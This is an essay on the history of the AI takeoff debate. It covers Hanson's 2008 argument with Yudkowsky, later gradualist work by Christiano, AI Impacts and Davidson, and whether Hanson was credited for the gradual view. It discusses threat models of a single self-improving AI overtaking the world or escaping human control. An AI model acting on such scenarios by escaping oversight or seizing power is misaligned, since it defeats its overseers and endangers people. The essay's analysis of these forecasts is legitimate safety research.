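# Did AI safety researchers credit Robin Hanson when they turned to continuous takeoff?

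## The 2008 debate and what Robin Hanson claimed

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has written since the 1990s about what machines with human-level abilities would do to the economy. In late 2008 he argued at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, about how such machines would arrive. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI system could improve itself fast enough to overpower everyone else, while Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, with many firms and machines sharing the gains. Ten years later Paul Christiano, Katja Grace and others made gradual arrival a leading view in AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI do what people intend. The first step in judging whether they owed that view to Hanson, and whether they told their readers so, is to establish what he claimed and when.

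Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson had a master's in physics and a doctorate in economics, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes, and had worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, according to his Reason contributor page, *Robin Hanson*. Yudkowsky had no doctorate and worked at the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He later moved his writing, including his half of the debate, to LessWrong, a separate community site, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias. A newcomer who arrived through LessWrong would therefore find Yudkowsky's posts there but would have to look elsewhere for Hanson's.

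Hanson and Yudkowsky first debated the subject in June 2008 and returned to it from November to December. They debated it live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to LessWrong's summary page, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's institute then published the whole exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), with a transcript of the live debate. Readers of the economics site Econlib (2013) were discussing the free electronic edition by early September.

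### Speed, continuity and locality

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to transforming it. People who disagree about takeoff are often disagreeing about different things, such as its speed, continuity or locality. Speed is how much calendar time takeoff takes. A continuous takeoff has no large leaps above earlier trends, but it might still be over in a couple of years if those trends are steep. In a local takeoff, one project or system outgrows everyone else combined, while in a global takeoff the growth spreads across many firms and countries.

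A foom is a very fast takeoff in which one AI system improves itself and far surpasses the rest of the world. It happens through recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI makes better AI, which is then even better at making AI. Christiano's "slow takeoff" of 2018 describes the growth of the whole economy, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year.

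### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky credited I. J. Good with the idea of an "intelligence explosion" and gave his own explanation of why one would happen. He treated intelligence as search, with a mind's power depending on how well it could find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. In "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" (June 2008), he argued that for nearly all of history, whatever did the searching stayed much the same while its products accumulated. Evolution produced cats, for example, but they did not change how evolution worked. Scientists built on earlier science with the same brains the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own code would break this pattern, because each improvement would be made to the searcher itself.

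In comments he expressed this as a change to an equation. A fixed researcher who makes steady progress follows *y* = *t*. If the progress already made sets the pace of further progress, the equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *y*, whose solution grows exponentially. The same change turns *y* = *t*² into d*y*/d*t* = *y*², whose solution reaches infinity in finite time. Yudkowsky granted that weak returns would produce no explosion. He thought the real curve would be either flat or explosive, and that only a narrow range of values would allow a smooth rise.

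Yudkowsky also held that intelligence comes mostly from architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that architecture comes mostly from deep insights. A small team with the right insights could therefore make a lot of progress alone. How long a "foom" took mattered less to him than the word suggests. In "What I Think, If Not Why" (11 December), he wrote that a foom lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week.

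### Hanson's reply

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that improve its other tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to expand suddenly once it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s as part of a plan to get better at building tools. Despite his unusual foresight, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. In "Friendly Teams" (15 November), Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

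Yudkowsky found the comparison bizarre. He said Engelbart's inventions did not speed up Engelbart's team's own engineering enough to keep the loop going. That's a fair objection to the example, but it leaves Hanson's point about where improvements come from largely intact. Hanson described the issue as lumpiness, meaning how far progress comes in a few large innovations instead of many small ones. In his list of factors that affect whether one competitor pulls away from the others, lumpy design widened the gap, while information leaks, shared standards and firms' need for each other's inputs narrowed it.

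Yudkowsky had not set out his argument in one place, so Hanson tried to summarize it in "AI Go Foom". By his summary, a machine can change more of itself than a brain can, so it improves faster, and its improvement speeds up as it gets smarter. Whatever grows fastest eventually overtakes everything else, however small it starts. Hanson objected in "Wrapping Up" (7 December) that such loops are everywhere. He argued that in a real economy dozens of factors speed up one another's growth, and the total is usually plain exponential growth with rare jumps. An equation that keeps only two of these factors and leaves out diminishing returns can go to infinity.

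Hanson then roughly calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it by about a million, which he thought nowhere near enough. He guessed that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to ruling the world. Yudkowsky disputed this figure. He allowed some years to reach a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI could build nanotechnology, with further growth after that. A million is six orders of magnitude, so Hanson's twenty insights would cover the middle stage on Yudkowsky's numbers, and the calculation settles little until both sides agree on what the AI has to do to win.

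The posts on sharing address locality more directly. Yudkowsky had argued that different AI systems store what they learn in incompatible forms, so they could not easily pool their knowledge and improve together. Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" (6 December) that new technologies vary widely at first and then converge, and that commercial developers try much harder than academics to make their products compatible. He distinguished a system's architecture from its content, the many small, separable pieces it accumulates. If AI improves mainly by gaining content, and most developers share an architecture, the AI sector might grow very quickly with no project far ahead of the rest.

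Hanson's most detailed scenario is in "Emulations Go Foom" (22 November). A brain emulation, or em, is software that copies a particular human brain. Nobody pays for a one per cent chance of building one while that costs a trillion dollars, but dozens of groups try once it costs less than a billion, and most fail within a decade. When one succeeds, Hanson found it hard to see how it could be much more than a year ahead, since he couldn't imagine many different ways to copy a brain. The leader still has to cut costs, satisfy regulators and find customers, while its rivals learn from its leaks. It may earn trillions without coming close to ruling the world. Sped-up emulations then design better chips, among other things, and the whole economy settles into a much faster rate of growth.

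Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, raised what may be the best objection to Hanson's argument, one that doesn't depend on a brilliant new architecture. The first project could scan the brains of a few loyal, capable people and run millions of copies, creating a workforce with shared aims and more unity than any human cartel has had. Hanson replied that firms would choose whom to scan based on sanity and earning power, and that copies would quarrel, as twins do. Shulman answered that no American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a firm in private hands. Hanson's case here rests on a guess about who would run the project, and neither man had much evidence on that question.

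Yudkowsky also objected that it is easier to show that AIs won't race ahead of each other than to show that all of them together won't race ahead of humanity, so a global takeoff could still be dangerous. Hanson disagreed about this too. He thought AIs would spare people because they would need the same property rights and institutions to keep peace among themselves. But he named locality as "the real sticking point". On 18 November he had put the chance of a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and had guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 10%.

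### The growth-mode argument

By 2008, Hanson had relied on economic history for ten years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message of 5 June 1998, described the history of the world economy as a series of growth modes, periods in which output doubles at a steady interval. Hanson suggested that a faster mode, with a doubling time between one month and four years, might begin within about fifty years.

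Hanson wrote the first version of the full paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, in September 1998 and revised it in May 2000. In the revision he fitted curves to estimates of world output going back two million years. His preferred model combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*), where a larger *a* means a sharper switch between them. Farming replaced foraging sharply (*a* = 2.4), but industry has been replacing farming so slowly (*a* = 0.094) that the changeover falls in 2020 in the model. That is why the model's industrial doubling time is only 6.3 years, when the actual economy was doubling in about 15. Hanson used the observed 15 years in his June 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*.

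| Growth mode | Doubling time, Hanson's model as revised in 2000 | Doubling time, IEEE Spectrum article, 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

In the model, farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. The growth of animal brains before humans gives a third ratio of about 150. Dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next doubling time of roughly two weeks. The 2008 figures are slightly inconsistent. Dividing 15 years by speed-ups of 60 and 250 gives three weeks to three months, and the published "week to a month" fits only with the older starting point of 6.3 years. Either way, world output would double several times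 a year.

Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by counting doublings. The economy doubled about nine times under foraging and seven under farming, and it had already doubled ten times under industry, which would make the transition overdue. Brain size doubled sixteen times before humans appeared, and if the industrial economy also doubles sixteen times, the transition would come around 2075.

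This forecast rests on two economic transitions and one biological one. Hanson knew this was little evidence, and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. He had also tested the model on data from before 1900. It estimated the industrial doubling time almost exactly (6.4 years), but put the changeover some forty years too late and predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, when the true figure was 37-fold. Yudkowsky's objection was more fundamental than the small sample. He argued that past growth came from human brains working at human speed, and that a trend gives little guidance once its cause has changed.

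Hanson's view does not quite fit gradualism, the expectation of a continuous takeoff. The magazine article opens with a "societal discontinuity" greater than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson complained on his blog that the published wording was too bold, but his own draft also used the word "discontinuity". He expected world growth to leave its old trend within a few years, though he expected innovations to accumulate gradually and the gains from them to be widely spread.

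Hanson also had a historical argument that the gains would spread. In *Outside View of Singularity*, posted on Overcoming Bias on 20 June 2008, he observed that early adopters had gained less of an advantage with each new mode of growth, because fewer generations now pass per doubling of the economy, information can spread without its holders displacing anyone, and economies depend on each other more. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe. One commenter replied that farming and steam engines are hard to keep secret, while an AI's code can sit on a private server.

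### Six claims

Hanson's position comes apart into six claims, and a person can hold some of them without the others.

1. *Many small innovations.* Progress in AI, as in other technology, comes mostly from the accumulation of small improvements. Hanson made the general point in the June 2008 article and applied it to AI teams on 15 November.
2. *No project outgrowing the world.* Leaks, trade and shared standards keep any one AI project from overtaking everyone else combined. He argued this on 20 June 2008 and defended it throughout the debate.
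3. *Economic history as the guide.* Past changes in growth rates are better evidence about takeoff than theories of how minds work. The growth-mode message of June 1998 already relies on this, and Hanson defended it as a method in June 2008.
4. *Emulations first.* People will copy brains before they work out how to write a mind from scratch. He said so in June 2008, and in November guessed that emulation would take two to six decades. The claim is separable from the first: in 2016 Hanson proposed a three-year study of a world in which AI comes from steadily accumulating software instead.
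5. *Other human-level AI far off.* On 18 November 2008 he accepted what he took to be the opinion of most older AI researchers, that success by direct programming was many decades away. He still thought machine intelligence of some kind more likely than not within a century.
6. *Most safety work can wait.* This one is later. In 2008 Hanson listed, among the points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed, that machine intelligence was "well worth considering now" and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. By September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought it the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and the money had other uses in the meantime.

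## The case for continuous takeoff from 2018 onward

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, published the essay "Takeoff speeds" on his blog on 24 February 2018, ten years after Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky. He told LessWrong readers that he expected a slow takeoff, that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed, and that he didn't feel he understood why.

Christiano thought both sides agreed about what superintelligent AI would do to the world but disagreed about the years before it. As he understood them, proponents of fast takeoff expected weaker AI to matter so little that growth would jump from 3% a year to 3,000%, with no period of 30% growth in between. He expected the world to be changing drastically already by the time the strongest systems arrived.

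Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build, so someone will probably build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. He also argued that this earlier AI would have nearly the same impact on economic growth and military power. If both claims are right, the world will change radically before the strongest AI exists. He guessed that AI able to produce 50% growth a year would come years, not months or decades, before AI able to produce 100%.

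The premise that a worse version comes earlier is hard to dispute. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a chat transcript in which Yudkowsky goes through the essay section by section, he grants that one can always find some precursor, but he disputes the premise about that version's impact. He wrote that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and that no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin carried a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a few ideas to earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go performance.

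Christiano's best argument for the premise about impact is commercial. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that would merely transform the world, and collect six months of absurd profits. This works if half the money buys roughly half the capability. Yudkowsky objected that it might not, if the system has to cross a threshold before it is very useful.

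Christiano thought that even a slow takeoff might take only a few years, and that people could easily fail to handle it unless they prepared. One reader replied that they had usually heard "slow takeoff" used with a vague implication that existing institutions would cope. Another argued that slow takeoff might be worse than fast takeoff, since a safe AI would have to compete with unsafe ones already operating. Christiano agreed that neither scenario was strictly easier.

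### Chimps and humans

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between chimps and humans. A chimp's brain is about a third the size of a human's, yet chimps have almost no technology. If a threefold increase in brain size and a little tuning made that much difference in evolution, a modest increase in computing power might make as much difference in AI.

Christiano replied that evolution had not selected for the ability to produce technology. It selected chimps for traits that helped them succeed as chimps, which overlap only slightly with the traits needed for science. Human intelligence helps groups of humans enormously, but selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation. Traits under selection change smoothly, but other traits can change very suddenly. AI companies will be optimizing for usefulness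 from the start, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly.

A reader asked about a harder case, the gap between an average person and the mathematician John von Neumann, since their brains were about the same size. Christiano thought his reply still applied, but more weakly, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability. Using an analogy with running speed, he compared going from average to von Neumann to making a car 50% faster. He then looked up how long each successive 50% increase in the land speed record had taken. The increases had come much faster than he expected, and he admitted that the analogy now seemed to undermine his point.

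The reply weakens an argument for a jump but gives little positive reason to expect smooth progress. Yudkowsky pressed this point, arguing that whatever evolution was selecting for, it added a fairly small number of genes to something like a chimp and got an animal that could eventually build nuclear plants. He concluded that some small changes to a mind open up many skills at once, and that AI developers might find one. A critic writing in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* called Christiano's argument influential but said few people had engaged with it. After engaging with it, the critic moved slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

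### The definition in numbers

Christiano's definition of slow takeoff requires world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. At 3% annual growth, output takes over twenty-three years to double. Doubling in eight years requires annual growth of about 9%, in four years 19%, in two years 41% and in one year 100%. If these four doublings happened in succession, world output would grow sixteenfold in fifteen years.

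The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. One reader missed this at first and thought any growing economy would meet the definition, since every one-year doubling falls within some four-year doubling. Three invented growth paths show how the test works.

| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Total growth, years 3 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
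| Gradual | 3% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 100% | 249% |
| Steep | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 10% | 32% | 100% | 54% |
| Sudden | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 100% | 13% |

The gradual path counts as slow takeoff because output more than doubles between the start of year 2 and the end of year 5. The sudden path falls far short of that. If growth was 3% beforehand, even the gradual path misses Christiano's companion prediction, because output doesn't quite double in the eight years before it doubles over years 5 and 6. Christiano had in mind a longer period of acceleration than the word "takeoff" suggests.

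The steep path doesn't meet Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, even though its growth rate roughly triples every year once it starts to rise, with no obvious break. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives a reason this could happen. If AI is a small part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until it is about to dominate it. Suppose everything else grows at 3% and AI output triples every year. World output then rises by 119% in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, world output rises by only 67% in those four years, and the takeoff is fast. Output doesn't jump in either case, so Christiano's definition is stricter than continuity.

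Yudkowsky objected to measuring takeoff by output for a different reason. He expected growth of around 5% a year right up until everyone dies. He argued that regulation and slow adoption hold back the economic effects of new technology, and that an AI that had escaped human control would not wait for regulatory approval. If he is right about adoption, world output could stay on trend while AI improved smoothly, and the test would classify the takeoff as "fast" for reasons largely unrelated to how the technology develops.

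### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* in the same week as Christiano's essay. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The page uses a cleaner measure than world output. It extends a metric's past trend and counts how many years of ordinary progress a single advance delivered at once.

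AI Impacts found that jumps of more than ten years by this measure were rare, at least on metrics people were trying to improve. It had verified about five such jumps. The group then considered about eleven reasons to think AGI would be an exception and found none convincing, but still called the question open.

One of those reasons was the intelligence explosion. AI Impacts answered, much as Hanson had in 2008, that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world, so someone has to show why this one would be different. Another reason was that a developer who has trained one AGI can run a huge number of copies. But any software company can copy its product, and the new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that was already widely used, so copying magnifies a jump that has some other cause.

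The group's answer on thresholds is cleverer but less secure. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would then jump without a jump in value for money, because the far better gun would also cost far more. AI Impacts offered this as theory and did not know how well the evidence supported it. The argument also works only if gunmakers know where the threshold is.

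The historical evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a set of case studies that the group kept expanding until April 2020. Researchers picked technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, found data on specific metrics, and compared each new record with the earlier trend. For example, if a metric stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by two a year, a new record of 800 represents a hundred years of progress at the old rate in only five years, which is a jump of 95 years. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

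They examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, from 63 events. Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century. Nuclear weapons jumped about 7,000 years ahead in explosive energy per weight, though they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive effect. The two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012, contained no jump of ten years or more.

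The researchers went looking for jumps, so these counts are closer to an upper bound than to a base rate. Some also depend on which curve is used for the past trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. About a third of the trends she studied had at least one clear jump equal to over a century of progress at the previous rate. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump, so a jump may be a warning of more fast progress.

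Her account of the first non-stop transatlantic flight also makes the threshold argument stronger than it was in 2018. Planes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first plane to cross non-stop, in 1919, went about four times as fast as the fastest liners. A believer in fast takeoff could argue that steady improvement in AI would likewise produce a sudden jump once AI could do without human help.

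### From Drexler to Davidson

Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave gradualists a different picture of advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), as a growing collection of services that each do a bounded task such as translating text or designing a chip. AI research is itself made of such tasks, so companies can automate more and more of it, and AI can speed up its own development without any single agent rewriting itself. Drexler's model bears on locality more than on speed, because the services could all improve very quickly without any one system outgrowing the rest.

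Rohin Shah, who moved into alignment research in 2017 and summarized the field's new work in his Alignment Newsletter, also came to expect continuous takeoff. He agreed that the dispute was mainly about the path to human-level AI, and he thought this path mattered a good deal. Some safety plans, including Christiano's, have weaker AI systems help people supervise slightly stronger ones. This can work even when progress is very fast, as long as each step is small, but a big jump would leave the supervisors too far behind to do it.

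Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson worked on forecasts at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Cotra's 2020 model, Bio Anchors, used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI. It then estimated when better algorithms and bigger budgets would make this training possible. Cotra assumed steady exponential improvement in algorithms and hardware, and was forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, not the shape of the takeoff.

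Davidson extended this framework in 2023 to estimate how long takeoff would last. He measured from when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority. AI at the 20% threshold would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, because world output is about $100 trillion, half of that pays for labour, and AI would do a fifth of that work.

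Davidson measured the gap between 20% and 100% in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Effective compute is the product of algorithm quality, computing power per dollar, and dollars spent on the largest training run. His best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, with anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. He then estimated in stages how long that increase would take.

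| Stage of the estimate | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- |
| Simple model, with only human investment driving progress | 8 years |
| More careful model of human investment | 12 years |
| AI also automates part of the research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median over many uncertain inputs, which lowers the typical gap | 4 years |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

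The model gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than ten months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than twelve years. Davidson's own median was also three years, and he expected superintelligence less than a year after takeoff ended.

None of this is evidence that takeoff will be continuous, because Davidson assumed that capabilities improve continuously with research effort and then calculated how fast they would improve. His result does show that a continuous takeoff can still be alarmingly fast. Scott Alexander, who had used the phrase "slow takeoff" himself, explained in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* why it was a misnomer. He compared continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

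### How large the turn was

The published arguments clearly changed. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the standard statement of the case for worrying about AI, relied on a sudden jump in one system's abilities. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Adamczewski observed that arguments without this assumption had recently become prominent, and named Christiano and Grace as people who dropped the assumption but kept the focus on alignment. It is less clear how many researchers changed their minds. The philosopher William MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that many of the most prominent people had stopped making Bostrom's arguments, but that he had no idea how common each view was.

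Some readers of Christiano's essay said it moved them towards continuous takeoff. One moved "quite strongly", though from what they called a position of ignorance. Another gave most of the credit to the section on chimps, and said they had previously taken slow takeoff to mean that AI would never gain much capability. A later reviewer thought the arguments had significantly shifted many people's opinions. But one reader who already knew Christiano's basic view became less inclined to believe it, because they had expected a careful essay to be more convincing. Christiano accepted this, noting that people who know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his reasons. These few comments come from people who chose to write one, and none is from a committed defender of fast takeoff who changed their mind.

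The best-known gradualists weren't converts in 2018 either. Readers who knew Christiano recognized the view as one he already held. Grace's group had published its first page on historical jumps in February 2015, and what she learned over the next five years moved her slightly towards jumps. Cotra, Davidson and Shah were newer to the subject and built their careers in it as the gradual view was gaining support. Davidson thanked Carl Shulman, a guest writer in the 2008 debate, for many of his core ideas. A good part of the turn to continuous takeoff therefore probably came from new researchers and from existing gradualists writing down their reasons.

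The change in belief was also narrower than a move from "sudden" to "gradual" suggests. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that people in alignment roughly agreed about what would happen after human-level AI, when progress would already be explosive. Yudkowsky's old argument about self-improvement can therefore still apply to the last stretch. Christiano also argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so growth should speed up well before the end.

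Yudkowsky rejected that addition in 2021. He noted that the reaction in a nuclear pile dies out at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and runs away at 1.001, though the two values are very close. Mediocre self-improvement, he argued, might come a month or an hour before great self-improvement. At several points he allowed that some useful AI might arrive earlier and make money, or even double world output over four years, but he answered that everyone would still die, so continuity had little bearing on his main worry.

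Not everyone who studied the historical evidence became a gradualist. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on the AI Impacts study and later put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70%, when Christiano put it at 30%. In a later comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, someone who appears to be Christiano raised his estimate to between 40% and 50%, but still gave less than 10% to a truly abrupt leap. Most of the increase came from scenarios close to the boundary of the 2018 definition, where AI's economic output grows smoothly but a little too quickly for a four-year doubling to finish first.

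## The view that the convergence went uncredited

No prominent writer seems to have argued publicly that AI safety researchers took up Hanson's view without crediting him. The nearest thing in print, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compares the accuracy of the two men's predictions. The case that researchers failed to credit Hanson rests on an inference from the absence of his name in places where a reader might expect it.

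This view is still reasonable. Hanson had argued for gradual progress ten years before Christiano's essay, and Yudkowsky's own institute had published Hanson's side of their debate in a book. People in the field could hardly have missed it. Scott Alexander, who read the debate as it happened, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that thousands of blog readers had watched it. He thought it had the standing of the Lincoln-Douglas debates or the Scopes Trial among transhumanists, people who hope technology will take humanity beyond its present limits. AI Impacts' 2018 reply about feedback loops was much the same as Hanson's. Christiano argued, as Hanson had, that growth would speed up across the economy before any one system pulled far ahead.

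This view requires only that Hanson argued the position first. Scholars usually expect someone who works out an idea alone to mention an earlier author who had it. By that standard, the test is whether a newcomer who read Christiano would find out that Hanson had argued the same side, not whether Christiano learned anything from Hanson. The standard is the weak point, because most of these texts are blog posts and web pages, and bloggers cite more loosely than academics do.

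### What the founding texts cite

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) opens with "Futurists have argued for years" about whether AGI will look like a breakthrough within a small group or an acceleration spread across the wider economy. This is close to a one-sentence summary of the 2008 debate, with "futurists" in place of both debaters' names. The match is imperfect because Christiano also counts a continuous acceleration within "a large firm" as slow takeoff, whereas Hanson's main concern was to deny that one firm would outgrow everyone else.

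Christiano links to "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a 2013 paper on what self-improvement would yield by Yudkowsky, the best-known opponent of gradual takeoff. He also links to AI Impacts, a group that shared his doubts about sudden jumps. Neither link goes to Hanson, who had argued the gradual side against Yudkowsky at book length. This is probably the best evidence that Hanson was overlooked. But Christiano was trying to persuade people who expected a fast takeoff, and a writer in that position cites the people he is answering. His short introduction on LessWrong names no one from the 2008 debate, not even Yudkowsky.

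AI Impacts' page about discontinuous progress credits almost nobody. The group describes the arguments for a jump as ones "we've seen", and a claim about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays several board games, as one "we have heard". It calls the intelligence explosion a widely discussed topic and supposes that better arguments for it probably exist, but doesn't name I. J. Good or Yudkowsky. It says it doesn't understand one argument well enough to pass it on, and a name there would have helped readers look the argument up. The only credit is for a picture, which came from a reading group on Bostrom's book.

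That page is hard to read as a snub to Hanson in particular. But a reader who finds its reply about feedback loops convincing can't tell from it that Hanson had made the same reply ten years earlier, and will probably credit AI Impacts.

Katja Grace's announcement of the page, *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), is more revealing because she did name someone in it. She told readers that Christiano "had basically the same idea at the same time" and pointed them to his account. She meant the idea of collecting and examining the reasons for expecting a jump, not the idea of gradual takeoff itself. Still, she mentioned a colleague who had done similar work that same day but not Hanson, who had done similar work in 2008.

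Grace knew the language of the debate. She asked readers to send in their favourite argument for "AI Foom" if she had missed it, and said that many people who had thought about the subject expected a "local takeoff". Hanson had used "foom" in the title of his summary of Yudkowsky's position, and had called locality the real sticking point between them. Grace also wrote that a written summary would be a good start, because the evidence often seemed to be in personal conversations. This is odd, since a book of arguments on both sides had already been published. Perhaps she didn't think the book had helped much. She called the debate over the years disappointing, because hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind.

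| Text | Does it name Hanson? | Does it link to Hanson or the 2008 debate? | Whom does it name or link to? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano, "Takeoff speeds" (February 2018) | Not in the opening, nor in the LessWrong introduction | Not established for the full essay | Yudkowsky's 2013 paper; AI Impacts |
| AI Impacts, page on discontinuous progress (February 2018) | No | Not established | No individual thinker |
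| Grace, announcement of that page (February 2018) | No | Not established | Christiano |
| Drexler, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Davidson, report on takeoff speeds (2023) | Not established | Not established | Thanks Carl Shulman, a guest writer in 2008 |

The last two rows can't count for either side. Links matter too, because a blogger can credit someone by linking to their work without naming them. The firm finding is therefore limited to three short texts that introduced the case against sudden takeoff to a wide readership in one week of February 2018, none of which presented it as Hanson's.

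### Where later writers begin the story

Fourteen months later, a LessWrong reader asked where the rebuttals were. The reader wrote that Christiano and AI Impacts had both published forceful and well-received take-downs of the arguments for fast takeoff, and that nobody established had answered at any length. The longer they went unanswered, the less likely the reader thought it was that believers in fast takeoff were right. In this account, the gradual side of the argument begins in February 2018.

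By then, Yudkowsky's arguments against a gradualist had been available as a book for about six years. The reader could fairly have wanted something newer, since Christiano had tried to answer arguments of that kind. Still, someone who knew the 2008 debate would have had less reason to treat a year's silence as evidence. Yudkowsky's institute replied that it had not had time for a thorough response and that nobody should take its silence for agreement. Another researcher, also surprised by the lack of an answer, said that most of their work now assumed continuous takeoff.

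One commenter in that discussion defended fast takeoff by citing "the lumpiness of innovation". The commenter argued that because innovations come in lumps, the first AI able to build something smarter than itself would start with a small but real lead, and a few rounds of self-improvement in under a day would then complete the takeoff. Hanson had used the word "lumpiness" in 2008 to explain why he doubted this would happen, but the commenter did not mention him.

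Alexander's 2022 article, the best-known retelling, begins with Hanson's side of the 2008 debate in a section headed "Prelude". Alexander then wrote that the "gradualist torch has passed to Paul Christiano", and described "Takeoff speeds" as revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. This acknowledgement appears in the main text of a widely read article, so it counts against any claim that the community forgot where the argument started. But Alexander also wrote that Hanson had expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, and that machine learning had since advanced much faster than brain uploading. He thought this "probably makes his position less relevant than in 2008".

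That reason has limited force. Hanson did expect emulations first, but his arguments about small innovations and leaky advantages apply to any technology, and he had applied them to hand-coded AI during the debate. Christiano could revisit those arguments. Alexander would have had a stronger case if he had said that Hanson worked out his most detailed takeoff scenario for emulations, so anyone who wanted a gradualist account of machine learning had to look elsewhere. That is a good reason for readers in 2022 to spend their time on Christiano, but it doesn't change who argued the point first.

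Alexander's summary also makes Hanson's view sound less radical than it was. He describes Hanson's AI revolution as gradual, with various people inventing various things over decades or centuries, as they did with gears, steam engines and railways. He leaves out Hanson's forecast that the world economy might start doubling every few weeks, so a reader could easily conclude that Christiano had the more dramatic view. The image of a torch also suggests that Christiano received something from Hanson, but Alexander offers no evidence of that. He does add that holding the torch is relative, since Christiano does not rule out a fast takeoff.

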